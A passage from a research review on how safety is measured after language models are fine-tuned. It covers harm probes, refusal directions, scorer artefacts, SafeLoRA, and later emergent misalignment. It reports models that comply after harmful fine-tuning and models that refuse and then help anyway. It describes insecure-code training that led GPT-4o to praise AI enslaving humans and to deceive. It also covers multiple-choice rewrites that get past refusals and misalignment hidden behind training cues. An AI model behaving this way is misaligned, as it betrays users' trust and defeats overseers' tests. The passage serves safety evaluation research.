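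Zhao and colleagues got different results depending on which token they examined. A chat template adds a few formatting tokens after the user's request. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model accepted resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused, so the same request resembled other accepted ones. Zhao and colleagues use "belief" to mean the group that a request's activations fall into, which involves much less than a person's belief does.

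Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the directions' roles from refusals alone. They therefore added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

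The second half of that result is weak evidence by itself, because "No" is also a typical refusal word. The model could still have replied "No" if the refusal direction had raised its estimate of harm while also promoting negative words. The bomb example in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides is stronger evidence. Adding the refusal direction changed the model's reply from "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally means that making a bomb could not cause harm. A direction that represented harm should have kept the reply at "Certainly". When a reader questioned whether this counted as refusal, the response in the discussion of the paper was that the direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by directly producing refusal words.

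The harm direction's effect has not held up equally well in every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding it reversed 33% of replies from a Qwen model. An initial result of 23% for Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same strength. Reblitz-Richardson also removed the refusal direction and measured moral judgement. In OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the judgement score fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. In Llama, the judgement score fell from 0.75 to 0.60, far more than after removing random directions. Refusal and judgement seem easier to separate in some models than in others.

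Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harm signal hardly changed. A monitor built on Qwen2's harm signal correctly identified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

### Six models after harmful fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues, who had found many safe non-refusals among their models' answers, tested in more detail what survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six safety-trained models from four families on up to 100 harmful examples. At 100 examples, refusals of AdvBench requests fell from at least 91% to at most 6%. Llama Guard rated between 84% and 98% of the answers unsafe, so the models had lost much more than the wording of their refusals.

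Lee and colleagues trained a probe on each original model's activations, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from the same collection, and applied it without retraining to the fine-tuned model. Across six models, four depths and three training runs, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. At most depths in most runs, the probe still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones very well, even though the fine-tuned models answered nearly all the harmful ones.

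Two comparisons weaken this result. A classifier based only on which words a request contained had an AUROC of about 0.84. The probe beat it in 67 of the 72 cases, but much of what a probe detects could be vocabulary. Lee and colleagues also trained probes on three base models without safety training. Those probes had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. Most of the signal therefore comes from pretraining, so its survival is poor evidence that anything from safety training remains.

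The exploratory post *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* offers similar evidence. Harm directions taken from late in pretraining had a modest effect when added to the finished assistant, while directions taken after any later stage of training worked much better. A base model seems to already have some representation of harm, and later training gives that representation more influence over the model's behavior.

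After fine-tuning, the probe's original cutoff held up much less well than its ranking. In 49 of the 72 cases, the cutoff classified at most 60% of the requests correctly, where guessing would give 50%. As in the example with six scores, fine-tuning had shifted the scores while largely preserving their order. In a related test where two-thirds of the requests were harmful, accuracy in some cases was about 33%, the same as labeling every request harmless.

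Lee and colleagues partly corrected the cutoff using only harmless requests. On new requests to the fine-tuned Llama, this raised average accuracy from 60% to 71%, with harmful and harmless requests weighted equally. But the model's own later layers don't receive this correction. If they respond to the level of the harm signal and not just to how it ranks requests, the shift in level could be one reason the model stopped refusing. A high AUROC therefore doesn't by itself show that recognition of harm was intact and only the response to it had changed.

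### Recognising harm and avoiding it

Even a perfect harm signal would not make a model safe. A forger, for example, uses skill at spotting fake banknotes to make better ones. A safe model must reliably withhold help when it recognises harm, and a probe measures at most the recognition. In Lee and colleagues' models, the harm signal mostly survived even though the models gave unsafe answers to nearly every harmful request.

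The surviving signal that a request is harmful rules out one explanation for the lost refusals, that the fine-tuned models can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at all. The signal alone doesn't show whether the models lost restraint or only changed their wording. But the same data are evidence against a change in wording alone, because the models had mostly stopped withholding dangerous instructions, which is a change in conduct.

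### What harmless fine-tuning changes

Training on harmful answers directly teaches a model to give them, but harmless training data could have a different effect. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's perception of harm or strengthens its tendency to comply. They computed a harm direction from harmful and harmless requests, and a compliance direction from refusals and harmful answers to the same requests. They then measured how far Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations moved along each direction after harmless fine-tuning.

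On harmful requests, the harm score barely changed, while the compliance score rose much more. Plots of the activations still showed harmful and harmless requests in separate groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise harm and had become more compliant in general. However, the harm score did move slightly towards "harmless", and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model had begun to classify harmful requests as harmless.

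The comparison between the two scores also has weaknesses. A shift of the same size may not mean the same thing along each direction. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and Lee and colleagues found that words alone could separate two such collections almost perfectly (AUROC 0.992). The compliance direction compares harmful answers with refusals, so it could partly represent apologetic wording. It does seem useful for prediction, since training examples that scored high on it damaged safety more than low-scoring ones. But that would be true whether it represented willingness to help or a direct style of answering that leads to harmful help.

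Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reach a similar conclusion by another method. They fine-tuned models on 100 examples from Alpaca, then converted the activations after each layer into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. For each layer they computed

$$m = \max(\text{refusal-word scores}) - \max(\text{compliance-word scores})$$

so that a positive $m$ favours a refusal. In a model with extra safety training, refusal words pulled ahead in the late layers. After fine-tuning, their scores still rose through the layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and higher.

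On this account, fine-tuning leaves the harm signal in place and disrupts its route to the output. But the measure covers only the first word of the answer, and a safe answer can begin with a word that isn't on the refusal list. The training was also severe, raising the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4% and lowering its score on a general knowledge test by nearly 14 points. When the same 100 examples were used with a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters, the attack success rate was 2.4%.

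Guo and colleagues argue that the safety representations must survive because refusals are so easy to restore. Training on ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0%. Starting each answer with a refusal phrase, with no further training, lowered it from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. But Qi and colleagues had shown that forcing answers to begin with an apology works just as well on base models that never had safety training, so we can't conclude from the phrase's effect that anything from safety training survived. The result with ten examples is better evidence, but how strong it is depends on how many examples a base model would need to reach the same rate.

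### Restoring the original activations

Activation patching tests which activations matter for refusing by changing them, which probes and word scores can't do because they only observe a model. Lee and colleagues ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, for the request and every token of the answer, and then ran the fine-tuned model's remaining layers.

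In Llama, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's brought back almost no refusals at layer 12 (0% to 5%), but 77% to 91% at layer 15. Activations from a harmless request had almost no such effect. The layer 15 result shows, as a probe could not, that the layers above 15 could still produce refusals after the harmful fine-tuning when they received the original model's activations.

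Patching shows that the fine-tuned model's later layers can still produce a refusal, but not that the model will refuse without the patch. The patch supplies everything that the original model has computed about the request up to the patched layer, perhaps including the decision to refuse. The experiment therefore doesn't reveal whether the fine-tuned model lacked a strong enough harm signal, the link from that signal to refusal, or something else. Lee and colleagues also counted the restored refusals by their wording, on requests in a chat, so the result is not yet evidence of restraint in other settings.

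Patching a late layer is even weaker evidence of where the damage lies. Guo and colleagues restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance words by replacing the final layer's activations with the original model's, and concluded that this layer was the main cause of the change. But hardly any computation remains after the final layer, so this patch comes close to copying the original model's first word. Lee and colleagues treat the recovery from the same patch as the most they could expect from patching any layer. The two groups also used different training data and methods, so their results need not agree on where the damage lies.

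In Llama, the best attempt at restoring only the refusal direction brought refusals of harmful requests back to 37%, against 92% originally. In Qwen, it brought them back to 98%, almost exactly the original rate, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, none of which the original model had refused. Testing only harmful requests would have made the repair look successful, even though the model had become far worse at telling them from harmless ones.

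### Two Qwen models with the same harm signal

In one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, fine-tuning came close to removing the form of refusal while leaving the restraint. When they trained all the layers of Qwen2.5-14B on 100 harmful examples, refusals disappeared and Llama Guard rated at least 92% of the answers unsafe. When they trained only the last two of its 48 layers, refusals still fell to between 6% and 13%, but Llama Guard rated at most 3% of the answers unsafe.

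Other models showed weaker versions of this split. In one set of runs on all six models, training could change only the later layers. In these runs, 30% of the answers matched no refusal pattern but Llama Guard classified them as safe, compared with 7% when training could change every layer. Nearly all of these answers were fluent, and two-thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal data from a company, one model repeated the request, added that this was illegal and unethical, and gave no program.

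A probe on the middle layers would do little to distinguish the two Qwen models. Training changed only the last two layers of one model, so its middle-layer activations, including the harm signal, are identical to the original's. The harm signal in the other model is still usable, with a probe AUROC of at least 0.75. Both models rarely refuse, but by Llama Guard's count one gives harmful help almost every time and the other almost never does.

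## Does the verdict on a fine-tuned model depend on the measure?

The two Qwen models' refusal rates suggest about equal damage, but their harm ratings from Llama Guard differ by roughly 90 points. Few cases are that clear. Most fine-tuning studies deal with differences of a few points, where the choice of measure can decide whether a checkpoint looks safer or more dangerous than its parent.

### Four scores for each checkpoint

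In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested how much the choice of measure matters. They fine-tuned four open models, Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 4 and 8 billion, on five harmless datasets. One was Alpaca, and the other four have answers that a program can check: school mathematics problems (GSM8k), science questions with written reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ).

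The researchers used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters. They tried four LoRA settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for 400 checkpoints in total. They tested each checkpoint on 1,840 harmful requests from four lists.

Two of their scores describe safety: compliance, as judged by SORRY-Bench's own scorer, and harm, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The other two scores describe ability. One is accuracy on the task that the model was trained for, and the other is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

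$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

Here $p(w_i)$ is the probability that GPT-2, an old and small model, assigns to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, given the tokens before it. If GPT-2 assigned every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Garbled text has a much higher perplexity.

Accuracy matters in a safety test because it determines which checkpoint people would use. It was generally highest after the fifth pass. The harm rate measured by Llama Guard generally rose during the first two passes and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as their parents by this measure. Qwen-4B was safer than its parent, which had given harmful answers to 27% of the requests, and only Llama-1B was worse. A study that stopped after one pass would have reported damage that was largely absent from the checkpoints people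 would choose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why the models recover.

Fraser and colleagues, at the same institute, had found no such recovery a year earlier. In their experiments, the compliance rate stayed high or kept rising up to the fifth pass. Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, since they counted compliance and the later study mainly counted harm. Both studies include Llama-1B. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained it on Alpaca, its harm rate fell between the first pass and the fifth while its compliance rate rose overall, so the same answers show the model recovering by one measure and getting worse by the other. The two studies also used different training settings, including a learning rate ten times higher in the later one, so the measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

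Safe non-refusals are one explanation for why compliance was generally higher than harm in these models. Another possible explanation is that SORRY-Bench and Llama Guard define harm differently. SORRY-Bench counts things like political persuasion and unqualified advice as unsafe, while Llama Guard uses its own list of hazards, so an answer could help with something on SORRY-Bench's list without breaking any of Llama Guard's rules. Someone would have to read the answers to find out how much of the gap, if any, comes from this difference.

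### Models that answer with one letter

ARC trains a model to reply with a single letter, and BoolQ trains it to reply "True" or "False". After this training, some checkpoints answered harmful requests the same way. When asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, a Llama-8B checkpoint trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard rated the reply unsafe. (The parent had said it couldn't fulfil the request and then offered cleaning tips anyway, so it also got an unsafe rating, with better reason.)

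The choice of measure can change the headline result. The most accurate Qwen-8B checkpoint trained on ARC, a set of school science questions, had a harm rate of 35.8%, about five times its parent's 6.8%. That increase may overstate the change in safety, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that many of the answers behind scores like this were incoherent. Among the Qwen-4B checkpoints, the harm rate measured by Llama Guard rose with perplexity. The researchers attribute Llama Guard's errors to answers unlike anything it was trained on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raises the same worry about the distorted text that some prompt attacks produce.

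A phrase list would also wrongly count "FALSE" as compliance, because it contains no apology. Other scorers can make a model look safer than it is. The instructions for SORRY-Bench's scorer define compliance as content that can directly assist with the request, so a stray letter should count as non-compliance. That label is correct, since a letter doesn't help anyone commit a crime, but it isn't evidence that the model has a safe disposition. The model might give full instructions if someone asked in a format it could handle.

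In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models, none of them newly fine-tuned, at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The models complied least at the highest temperature, 1.0. Larsen suggests that this apparent gain in safety may have occurred because the models became less coherent and failed to engage with the request, rather than because they became more careful.

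A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Let $q$ be the share of incoherent answers, $\alpha$ the harmful share among the coherent ones, and $f$ the share of incoherent answers that the scorer flags as harmful. If the scorer makes no mistakes on coherent answers, the measured harm rate is

$$H_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)\,\alpha + q f$$

Suppose a parent model is always coherent and gives harmful answers 5% of the time. After fine-tuning, 40% of its answers are incoherent, and 5% of the rest are harmful. A scorer that flags 80% of the incoherent answers as harmful gives a harm rate of 35%, while a scorer that flags none of them gives 3%. An evaluator using the first scorer would conclude that fine-tuning made the model much more harmful, and one using the second would conclude that it made the model safer, even though the coherent answers are as harmful as before.

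The obvious remedy is to remove incoherent answers before computing a rate, as *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark covering 18 languages, does. It discards an answer if the text is in neither the expected language nor English, if the software can't identify the language confidently, if too many characters are invalid, or if the answer has fewer than 20 characters. Nearly every answer passed. The length rule would catch one-letter replies, but it would also discard "I can't do that.", which has 16 characters. Discarding short refusals would raise a terse model's attack success rate (ASR) without the model complying with any more requests.

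Perplexity measures whether text looks ordinary, so a fluent answer to a different question would pass. High perplexity is a useful warning, but an evaluator who sees it still has to read some answers. Whichever check evaluators use, they should report how many answers it removed. If only 60% remain, for example, a rate based on them may describe an easier or harder set of requests than the original list.

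If a fine-tuned model now answers only with letters, filtering may leave almost nothing to score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest putting the harmful requests into the format of the fine-tuning task, which is also the format users will use. They cite a 2026 finding by Yuheng Chen and colleagues that rewriting harmful requests as forced multiple-choice questions can get past refusals. A model that answers only with letters could therefore have a low harm rate on the usual requests and still pick the harmful option when a user gives it four options.

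### One model, two lists of requests

The choice of test requests can change the conclusion, even when the answers are coherent and the scorer stays the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-8B on mathematics problems with four LoRA settings and averaged the results. With Llama Guard as the scorer, the final harm rate was well below the parent model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent.

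The two lists contain different kinds of requests. SORRY-Bench has ten requests for each of 44 categories, which range from terrorism to medical advice. BeaverTails-Intent has 500 requests that GPT-4o labelled as harmful in intent, and leaves out innocuous and dual-use ones. In a check of 100 requests, people agreed with 78% of GPT-4o's labels, so the selection is imperfect. The model got worse on BeaverTails-Intent, and a provider that mainly worries about users with bad intentions should probably still give that list more weight.

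Pooling the results would have hidden the difference between benchmarks. Over all 1,840 requests, the most accurate LoRA checkpoint for this model and dataset had a harm rate of 6.9%, against 5.1% for the parent, which looks like a small general decline in safety. Fine-tuning did no measurable damage on SORRY-Bench, so a defence tested only on that benchmark would have had nothing to repair.

### What a safety-preserving method gains and costs

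Researchers mostly use these measures to decide whether a new fine-tuning method protects safety. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed one of the best-known methods, usually written SafeLoRA. It compares two published versions of a model, the base model and the assistant that the developer made from it. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's parameters from the assistant's to get a matrix $V$, which records what the assistant training changed. If $\Delta W$ is the addition that LoRA has learned for that layer, SafeLoRA computes

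$$\Delta W' = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}\,\Delta W$$

where $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$. This keeps the part of the addition that lies along directions in which the assistant training had moved the model. If $\Delta W$ and $\Delta W'$ point in similar directions, SafeLoRA leaves the layer alone. If their similarity is below a threshold, it uses $\Delta W'$ instead. The method needs no extra data or training. However, $V$ also contains everything else that assistant training taught, such as following instructions, so it isn't a pure record of safety.

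Hsu and colleagues reported both a phrase-based attack success rate (ASR), the share of answers containing no refusal phrase, and GPT-4's average harm rating from 1 to 5. After ordinary LoRA training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 86.7% and an average rating of 2.25. SafeLoRA reduced these to 6.7% and 1.09. Both scores favour SafeLoRA, but they give very different estimates of the original damage. Training the same model on 100 harmful examples produced an ASR only nine points higher, at 95.8%, but an average rating of 4.66. With an average of 2.25, at most (2.25 − 1)/4, or 31%, of the answers from the Alpaca-trained model could have been rated 5. More than half of its answers therefore contained no refusal phrase but were rated below 5.

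The two measures give opposite results for a rival defence, which adds safety examples tied to a secret prompt. After training on Alpaca, it had a slightly lower ASR than ordinary LoRA (83.3%) and a slightly higher harm rating (2.56). The differences are small, but a paper that reported only one measure would have shown the defence as either slightly better or slightly worse than LoRA, depending on the measure.

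Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran their own tests of SafeLoRA. These are their results for the two 8-billion-parameter models on Science10k, with harm rated by Llama Guard.

| Science10k | Llama-8B, accuracy | Llama-8B, harm | Qwen-8B, accuracy | Qwen-8B, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | 48.1% | 5.1% | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 74.1% | 3.6% | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 67.7% | 3.3% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
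| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 69.9% | 6.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

For Llama-8B, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint lost more than six points of accuracy and reduced harm by a third of a point, or about six answers out of 1,840. For Qwen-8B, it lost ten points of accuracy and harm rose. Ordinary LoRA had already left both models slightly safer than their parents, so there was little for a defence to fix.

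The rows are also not quite comparable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the ordinary LoRA checkpoint for its accuracy, but the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint for its harm score on the same requests that appear in the table. Picking the lowest of many noisy scores makes a method look better than it is. It is fairer to compare the most accurate checkpoint of each kind, and by that comparison SafeLoRA nearly doubled the harm rate for both models on this dataset. In the same comparison across all 16 pairings of model and dataset, SafeLoRA had lower harm in 11 and higher harm in five, though two of the differences are under 0.05 points.

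SafeLoRA did much better elsewhere. With Qwen-8B on the mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 76.8% to 81.6% and lowered harm from 7.0% to 5.9%. The most striking result is for Qwen-4B on ARC, where harm fell from 48.7% to 5.8% and accuracy fell by one point. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard labelled single letters from the ARC-trained Qwen-4B as unsafe. Much of the 43-point improvement could therefore come from the model writing ordinary sentences again, which can't be distinguished from a gain in safety without a coherence score.

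SafeLoRA's benefit also depends on the model in *CSULoRA* (2026). Harmful fine-tuning raised the attack success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 2.7% to 60.6%, and SafeLoRA at its default threshold left it at 62.1%. Gemma-3-4B's rate with SafeLoRA was 4.0%.

### Changes that come from chance

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are fixed by a number called the seed. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama-1B model after four passes over Dolly fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Most gaps were smaller, but if a new defence lowered the score by nine points in a single run, the seed alone might explain the drop.

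The fine-tuned Llama models always had a higher average score at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that someone with only one model could have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference for the Mistral models. Results from repeated tests of one model at 0.7 generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One checkpoint was given the same request twice, to write abuse about Asian students, and it scolded the user the first time but wrote the abuse the second.

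Larsen measured this kind of variation on a larger scale, collecting 20 answers to each of 876 harmful requests from each of four models, using four temperatures and five seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one of the labels "refuse", "partial" and "comply". For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the verdict from all the samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text. Many of these differences will cancel out in an overall refusal rate, so they matter more for studies of particular requests.

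Differences between training runs don't cancel out when the evaluator adds requests. Suppose that runs differ with a standard deviation of three points, and that the true rate is 20%. One run tested on 440 requests has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{20 \times 80}{440}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

Testing the same run on 10,000 requests only lowers this to 3.0. Testing five runs on 440 requests each, with no request repeated across runs, lowers it to 1.6. The three-point figure is invented, but adding runs helps more than adding requests to a single run whenever runs differ noticeably.

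In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested two defences meant to survive further fine-tuning. Even with almost the same set-up as the original tests, changing the random seeds made both defences fail in some runs. Using different training software or slightly changing the prompt template could also alter the result considerably.

### A defence that refuses more and one that harms less

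Akram and colleagues compared defences by fine-tuning protected versions of Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples. Booster kept half its refusals and had a moderation score of 0.401. VaccineBooster kept only 20% but had the safest score, 0.315. Someone who wants a model that visibly declines would therefore pick Booster, while someone who wants less harmful text would pick VaccineBooster.

With ten requests, though, 50% means five refusals. The usual interval for a share measured on so few cases is the Wilson interval. For an observed share $\hat p$ out of $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

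$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Five refusals out of ten are consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from 24% to 76%, and the difference between five refusals and two is not statistically significant ($p = 0.35$). When Akram and colleagues trained and tested VaccineBooster again with identical settings, it kept 40% of refusals instead of 20%. They estimate that reliably distinguishing 50% from 20% takes about forty requests per defence, and distinguishing 50% from 40% takes several hundred. The experiment is best read as showing that such a trade-off could exist.

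They also report a flawed harm score, which gave an answer ten points for each word it contained from a list of alarming words. A refusal that called the request "harmful and illegal" and declined to "address" it would get 30 points, while dangerous instructions that avoided the listed words would get none. The score fell after harmful fine-tuning for two of the three defences, probably because the refusals containing those words had disappeared.

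Fraser and colleagues found a milder version of this with toxicity, which they measured with a Google moderation tool that scores text from 0 to 1. Two fine-tuned models were asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One produced a vague remark about the economy (0.04) and the other a string of abuse (0.90), but SORRY-Bench's scorer marked both as fulfilling the request. In the example about Asian students, the answer that scolded the user scored 0.55, close to the abusive answer's 0.65. Toxicity scores distinguish degrees of nastiness that a refusal count misses, but they also rise when a refusal repeats the user's words.

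### What to report together

These studies support reporting at least four scores for both the parent model and the fine-tuned checkpoint, with safety and coherence scored on the same answers. A fifth score would cover refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which neither Vishnubhotla and colleagues nor Fraser and colleagues measured.

| Measure | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Refusal or compliance on harmful requests | A loss of refusals that goes unnoticed because the harm score has not moved |
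| Harm in the answers, from a scorer that also sees the request | Counting safe non-refusals as dangerous, or an apology followed by help as safe |
| Share of incoherent answers | Gibberish or one-letter replies as the cause of a change in the other scores |
| Accuracy on the fine-tuning task, and on a general test | A defence that looks safe because the model learned little, or a fall in harm that is only a fall in ability |
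| Refusals of harmless lookalikes | A good score that comes from refusing nearly everything |

The fourth row includes a general test because a model can do well on its new task but lose ability elsewhere. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing fine-tuned models only for high harm scores could select ones too impaired to help a criminal much in practice. In one case, accuracy on a test of knowledge and reasoning dropped from 59% to 18%.

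The scores are most useful together. If compliance rises, harm stays level and the answers are coherent, the model is probably giving more safe non-refusals, and reading fifty of them would show whether it is. If compliance and harm both rise in coherent answers, a change of phrasing can't explain the result. If harm and incoherence both rise, the harm score means little until someone removes the incoherent answers and recalculates it.

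Evaluators should give results for each list of requests separately, at the temperature users will get, and from several training runs. Fraser and colleagues managed five runs with small models, and they admit that the cost is a serious obstacle with larger ones. Someone who can afford only one run can still publish an interval around each rate, as long as readers know that it leaves out the differences between runs.

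## Can a model keep refusing while its other behaviour gets worse?

Refusal, harm and coherence scores all measure how a model answers the requests on a test list, and most of those requests are openly harmful. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as giving dangerous advice to a user with an ordinary problem or attacking a stranger's software during a legitimate job. If fine-tuning can make this behaviour worse without reducing refusals, we can learn little about it from a steady refusal rate.

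### The logic of a double dissociation

Neuropsychologists commonly argue that two abilities are separate by finding a pair of opposite patterns called a double dissociation. For example, some people with brain damage understand speech well but can barely produce it, while others speak fluently but understand very little. The first pattern alone would prove little, because speaking might just be the harder task and so the first to suffer from any damage. But damage to a single ability, however mild or severe, can't produce both patterns.

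The argument carries over to fine-tuned models. Suppose that a single quantity $D$, general safety, determined both a model's refusal rate $R$ and a score $C$ for its other conduct, and that both scores rose or stayed level whenever $D$ rose. Now take two checkpoints from the same parent. Checkpoint 1 refuses less often than checkpoint 2 but otherwise behaves better:

$$R(D_1) < R(D_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad C(D_1) > C(D_2)$$

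The refusal rates imply that $D_1$ is smaller than $D_2$, but the conduct scores imply that it is larger, so no single quantity could have produced both. A checkpoint that loses refusals and keeps its good conduct would not be enough to rule out a single quantity, because conduct might respond more slowly when $D$ falls.

This supports only a limited conclusion, because two scores can dissociate in this way and still have much in common, as speaking and understanding do. The differences also have to be larger than the noise in the scores.

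One of the Qwen models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned comes close to checkpoint 1, since it nearly stopped refusing but rarely gave harmful help. The other half of the argument is that a model can keep refusing while its behaviour gets worse. In the simplest case, a fine-tuned model opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful answer, as Kazdan, Puri and colleagues found in *No, of Course I Can!* (2026). A scorer that reads the whole answer can catch that, but a model that properly refuses harmful requests and misbehaves elsewhere is harder to notice.

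### Models trained to write insecure code

Researchers found such a model by accident and first described it in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues give a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant replied with code containing a security flaw, without comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks.

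Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans or praised Nazi ideology, and others gave harmful or illegal advice. A GPT-4o judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The researchers excluded incoherent answers and counted ratings below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

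The researchers trained three comparison groups of models to find out what caused the misalignment. One learned from very similar examples with secure code. Another learned from the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, such as for educational purposes. A third learned to comply with harmful requests. None of the three developed similar misalignment.

The third group matters most here, because it shows the reverse pattern.

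| GPT-4o fine-tuned to | Explicit harmful requests | Open, harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code without saying so | Typically still refuses | Misaligned in 20% of answers |
| Comply with harmful requests | Complies | No similar misalignment |

An evaluator who counted refusals would rank the insecure-code model as much safer than the other model, but one who asked both for marriage advice would rank it as less safe. This double dissociation occurs within one study, so differences between developers or test sets can't explain it.

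In Lee and colleagues' experiment with the Qwen models, the wording of a refusal did not reliably show whether the model had withheld harmful help. Here the models trained to comply did help with harmful requests, so their low refusal rate was accurate. But whether a model withheld harm when asked for it did not reliably show whether it would volunteer harm unasked. A refusal rate could therefore perfectly measure how a model treats harmful requests and still miss a large part of what people mean by safety.

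The comparison with training data in which users asked for insecure code suggests why refusals survived. The code was the same in both datasets, so Betley and colleagues think the model picked up on the assistant's apparent intent to harm a user who trusted it. Nothing in the training data showed the assistant obeying a malicious user. That may be why the model became worse towards innocent users but still tended to refuse malicious ones, though no experiment in the paper tests this directly.

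The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions, so it is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would get a misaligned answer. The rated models were also fine-tuned from the same model that judged them. But the insecure-code models also differed markedly from the comparison groups on two existing benchmarks, one for ethical violations in text-based games and one for repeating common falsehoods, and they were more likely to deceive.

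### How well the finding has held up

Betley and colleagues cite later work from 2025 in which Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced misalignment rates of up to 40% with training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Other groups produced misalignment with flawed legal and car-maintenance advice, and with examples of cheating on harmless tasks. The effect is generally stronger in more capable models. It is nearly absent in GPT-4o-mini and reaches about 50% in GPT-4.1.

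*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that its new datasets also produce the effect and offers a partial explanation. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn only to give bad medical advice, or to be harmful in general, and both would fit the training data equally well. The general solution was more stable and more efficient. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects.

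*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival account, in which fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier alignment. If that alignment wore away evenly, refusals would disappear too, but they mostly stay. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a Qwen base model, which had no alignment training to lose. That result is hard to interpret. The base model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where a line of code that displays "join my cult" could count as either insecure or misaligned. Erosion may well contribute to the effect in models that have had alignment training, but it would have to leave refusals mostly intact.

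The format of the question affects these results. Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect for harmful requests after fine-tuning on lists and poems. When asked to answer in a Python template, all the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had seemed fine when asked in plain English. Multiple-choice questions can also give different results from free text, so a test in one format doesn't reliably predict results in the other.

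A fix for misalignment can appear to work only because the usual test no longer detects the problem. Earlier researchers found that models trained on insecure code gave fewer misaligned answers to the standard questions if the system prompt during training told them to be an evil assistant. The idea is that the model then ties its bad behaviour to that instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still gave misaligned answers when the system prompt contained a cue from the training, such as a statement that they write insecure code. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. So the open questions that exposed the weakness of refusal tests can also miss misalignment.

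### Training on cases like the test

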